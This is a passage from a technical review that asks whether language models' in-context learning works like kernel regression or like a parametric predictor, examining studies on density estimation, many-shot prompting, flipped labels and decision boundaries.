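However, the transformer processes all the labelled rows before it finishes representing the query, so the representation can already contain a prediction. At the extreme, it could place every row it classifies as diabetic at one point and all others at another, leaving the kernel only to recover that classification. Representing patients by a risk score would also place those with similar glucose levels close together. KernelICL therefore shows that a model can use a visible comparison as its last step with little loss in performance,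 but the earlier layers could still compress the table into a few parameters.

### Statistical rules fitted to a model's outputs

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, gave models up to 200 random two-digit numbers and read off the probability of every possible next number. They compared LLaMA-2's estimates with two standard methods. A Bayesian histogram counts how often each number has occurred, adds one to every count, and converts the results into probabilities. Kernel density estimation instead places a small bump at each observed number and averages the bumps:

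$$\hat p(x) = \frac{b_h(x - x_1) + \dots + b_h(x - x_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the observed numbers, and $b_h$ is a bump of width $h$ and area 1. In standard theory, the width shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it requires 32 times as much data.

A kernel estimator with an adjustable width and shape closely reproduced LLaMA-2's estimates, including those for irregular distributions. The fitted width shrank much faster than $n^{-1/5}$, and the bumps were more sharply peaked than a bell curve. The same estimator could not reproduce the Bayesian histogram, so its close fit to LLaMA-2 was not guaranteed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has a softer kind of induction head, which raises the probability of numbers similar to those in the prompt as well as exact repeats.

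The fit is looser than a two-parameter fit would normally be, because a new width and shape were chosen at every prompt length. It also gives little evidence about what the model stores. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so 100 counts contain everything that either method needs, however long the prompt. A model could store those counts, discard the list and still produce kernel-like estimates.

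*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on random functions of one to four variables, drawn from Gaussian processes, for which the best predictor is known. With up to 49 demonstrations, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and stayed well below the expected error of nearest-neighbour prediction. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest model.

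The nearest neighbour is a very weak standard here. Akata and colleagues report variances of 0.001 each for the functions and the noise, so a predictor that always answers zero has an expected squared error of 0.002. The nearest neighbour copies one noisy output and is scored against another, so its expected squared error is at least 0.002 even when the two inputs coincide. A model could beat it by giving roughly the average output every time.

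This may also explain why the models did about as well with four variables as with one. In four dimensions, even the nearest of 49 random inputs is usually too far away to help much, so the best prediction is close to the average. Comparing the models with a predictor that always gives the average of the demonstrated outputs would show how much of each function they learned.

Akata and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were most probable under the roughest type of Gaussian process they tried. But the same analysis also favoured the rough type when they applied it to predictions from a smooth Gaussian process, because rough processes allow a wider range of predictions. After they corrected for this, smoother processes sometimes fitted the language models' predictions better, though a preference for functions that vary over short distances remained.

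### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) measured much longer learning curves on five text-classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. One task, for example, was to classify the reason for a customer's message to a bank. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and some curves were still rising past 2,000 demonstrations. At about the same time, Agarwal and others found that Gemini 1.5 also gained from many-demonstration prompts, in both classification and text generation.

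A parametric predictor could produce such long gains because these tasks have many parameters to learn. If 151 labels are equally common, ten random demonstrations cover at most ten of them, and 150 cover about 63 per cent on average. A predictor that stores one average vector for each label has a fixed capacity, but it would keep improving as new labels appeared and its averages became more precise.

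Bertsch and colleagues gave two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from the dataset with 151 labels. The larger models' accuracy levelled off sooner than that of the smaller models, and part of the early gain came from learning which labels were allowed. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may level off at a different number of demonstrations.

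The choice of demonstrations mattered most in short prompts. On the banking dataset, choosing demonstrations that shared words with the query added 51.5 points when the prompt had one demonstration, but only 4.9 points when it had 1,500. A non-parametric predictor would behave this way, because a large random sample already contains close neighbours. But with 77 possible labels, a single well-chosen demonstration also tends to show the right label, which a random one rarely does, so the advantage in short prompts could come largely from copying that label.

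Adding demonstrations does not help with every task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found gains in classification and summarisation but no clear trend in translation or reasoning. They also separated tasks where a few similar examples are enough from tasks that require all the examples. The best of 12 models did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second kind at 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which deals with languages that have little training text, notes that earlier studies with hundreds of examples did not always get their best results from the longest prompts.

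Models can also use demonstrations less efficiently as prompts get longer, even while accuracy is still rising. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, compared transformers with the best possible Bayesian estimator in simplified settings. The transformers used the first demonstrations about as efficiently as the estimator did, but fell well behind it in long contexts. Accuracy can therefore plateau because a model fails to use new evidence that a better predictor could still learn from.

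### Blocking attention between demonstrations

Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the demonstrations have to be processed together. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt, while the query could still attend to everything. On the banking dataset, blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered 95 per cent of the accuracy of full attention, but accuracy was near zero with blocks of fewer than ten.

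They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the query can retrieve relevant examples, and that the model does not build a better decision rule as it processes the prompt. The experiment shows that distant demonstrations need not interact. But a good deal of joint processing remained, because the extra blocks allowed a demonstration in a block of 50 to attend to as many as 199 others.

A compact summary would not require the demonstrations to interact either. For example, a least-squares slope can be calculated from two sums. Each demonstration contributes a separate term to each sum, and attention from the query could add these terms at the final position. Blocking attention between demonstrations therefore rules out a summary that the model must refine across the whole list, but not one that it can compute by adding separate contributions at the end.

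The effect of demonstration order is also evidence against plain kernel regression, whose formula ignores order. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. The model may need contrasting examples nearby to represent each demonstration well, and in a sorted prompt most demonstrations are near only others with the same label. Random reordering had less effect in longer prompts, changing less than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten.

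### Decision trees, nearest neighbours and small networks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) compared four language models with classical methods on tasks that require as little knowledge of language as possible. One task was to decide whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether one string is the reverse of another. The models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, received up to 100 demonstrations. For five tasks, de Wynter also trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, and reported the best of the three.

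| Task | Best language model | Average of models, best prompt | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 90% | 80% | 95% (small network) |
| Find a fixed pattern | 96% | 94% | 87% (nearest neighbours) |
| Check a reversal | 77% | 61% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Check stack operations | 92% | 73% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 94% | 81% | 84% (decision tree) |

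About 5 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a perfect method would score about 95 per cent. The best language model beat the classical methods on every task except counting zeros, while the average model beat them on only two of the five.

The classical methods and the language models received different information, so the comparison does not measure which learns more from the same data. The classical methods trained on 2,000 examples, 20 times the most that the language models received. But the language models' best prompts usually included a description of the task or worked-out steps, which the classical methods could not use. A model given a description of the rule can apply it without learning it from the demonstrations.

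Average accuracy across the models peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations. With that many, the wording of the instructions mattered less, and prompts with random words in place of the instructions performed almost as well as normal prompts. Performance declined as the test strings became less like the demonstrations, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning, but that it is fragile and relies too heavily on statistical features of the prompt.

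That conclusion concerns generalisation and does not establish the mechanism. The classical methods, which included both parametric and non-parametric predictors, also got worse on unfamiliar strings, except when counting zeros. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but remain fragile.

### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

Changing the labels in the demonstrations distinguishes the explanations more clearly than measuring accuracy on ordinary prompts. Suppose a model classifies film reviews with 90 per cent accuracy, and an experimenter then swaps "positive" and "negative" in every demonstration. Pure kernel regression would still score 90 per cent by the swapped labels, because its formula treats the two labels alike. A model that only retrieves ordinary sentiment classification would score 10 per cent. If the demonstration labels were random instead,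 kernel regression would fall to chance, while the retrieving model would still score 90 per cent by the original labels.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models' predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn new tasks from them. This contradicts the argument by Min and others (2022) that models learn nothing about the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt. However, models learned flipped labels more slowly than arbitrary ones, and arbitrary ones more slowly than the usual ones. With flipped labels, accuracy levelled off below its usual value.

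The plateau is the most informative part because a strong initial belief in the usual labels cannot easily explain it. Suppose the model's initial odds favour the usual labels by a million to one, and each demonstration is nine times as likely under the flipped labels. Seven demonstrations would reverse the odds, since $9^7$ is about 4.8 million. With more demonstrations, an ideal Bayesian predictor would follow the flipped labels completely. A persistent shortfall suggests that the model keeps adding a preference for the usual labels, stored in its weights, to the evidence in the prompt, however long the prompt becomes.

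*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated an experiment by Wei and others that flips a growing share of the labels in 16 demonstrations. Learned preferences were easier to override in larger models than in smaller ones, which also made the larger models more vulnerable to wrong labels. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that large models benefit most from demonstrations with arbitrary symbols.

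*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a more recent replication, swapped "yes" and "no" in its tasks and still found that training strongly influenced the answers. In-context learning alone did very badly, while models fine-tuned to use demonstrations of the task did much better. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning appeared to beat both, but only because it was close to guessing. The other models scored lower because they solved the original problem and gave the answer that the swap had made wrong.

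When a model cannot rely on knowledge from training, random labels lower its accuracy, as kernel regression predicts. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer trained on artificial classification problems was 78.3 per cent accurate, and shuffling the labels reduced this to 49.6 per cent. Removing all information about the order of the demonstrations made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell to chance when the experimenters froze the weights that determine attention scores, so the model could not do the task without learning its own measure of similarity.

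In theory, pretraining on many tasks can make retrieval the main process. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assume that training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They prove that a model can then identify one of these tasks from a limited number of demonstrations, and they describe in-context learning more as identifying a task than learning it. The flipped-label results show that language models partly identify tasks and partly learn them, since models can follow a reversed rule but have trouble ignoring the familiar one.

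### Why a learning curve cannot identify the mechanism

A parametric predictor with enough parameters can follow the same learning curve as a non-parametric one over a wide range of sample sizes. Suppose two predictors learn a smooth function of one variable by dividing the input range into intervals and fitting a line in each. The first has fixed capacity and always uses 20 intervals. The second adds intervals in proportion to $n^{1/5}$, the best rate for such functions, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If 20 intervals are ideal for 400 demonstrations, the second predictor uses about 15 for 100 demonstrations and 26 for 1,600. Each predictor's error comes partly from noise, in proportion to the number of intervals divided by $n$, and partly from the curvature that straight lines miss. The table gives the expected squared error relative to its value at 400 demonstrations.

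| Demonstrations | 20 intervals | Growing number of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

From 100 to 1,600 demonstrations, the fixed predictor's error is at most about 21 per cent higher, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in experiments with a few hundred test questions. At 40,000 demonstrations it is about eight times as high, but most experiments use far fewer.

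Equally accurate predictors can also make very different predictions. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models labelled points in a plane as demonstrations and asked them to classify every point on a 50 × 50 grid. With more demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B rose much like that of two classical methods, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The classical methods divided the plane along a smooth boundary, but the language models produced scattered patches of each label, even when a straight line separated the two classes. Adding demonstrations did not remove the patches.

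The patches also changed with the order of the demonstrations and the names of the labels. Plain kernel regression depends on neither, and with a smooth kernel it would produce a smooth boundary. A straight-line rule doesn't fit the patches either. Test accuracy didn't reveal these irregularities, probably because test points come from the same regions as the demonstrations, while the grid also covers the space in between. Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 other classification problems made its boundaries smoother, so the architecture doesn't make the patches unavoidable.

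Two models can perform similarly even if they have different architectures or use different algorithms. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* reports that feed-forward networks, which have no attention, learn standard artificial tasks about as well as transformers given the same amount of computation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, cites transformers trained on least-squares problems that failed when the distribution of prompts changed, which should not have happened if they were really carrying out least squares.

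A more direct test would change the output of one demonstration and record how far the prediction moves. In kernel regression, the demonstrations most similar to the query have the most influence. For a line through the origin, raising the output $y_i$ by one changes the prediction at $x$ by

$$\frac{x_i\,x}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

so the demonstrations with the largest inputs have the most influence, wherever the query is. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the query 1, the demonstration at 3 has three times the influence of the one at 1, although the one at 1 matches the query exactly. Repeating this for many queries would show which rule a model's predictions follow, at any prompt length and without access to its activations.
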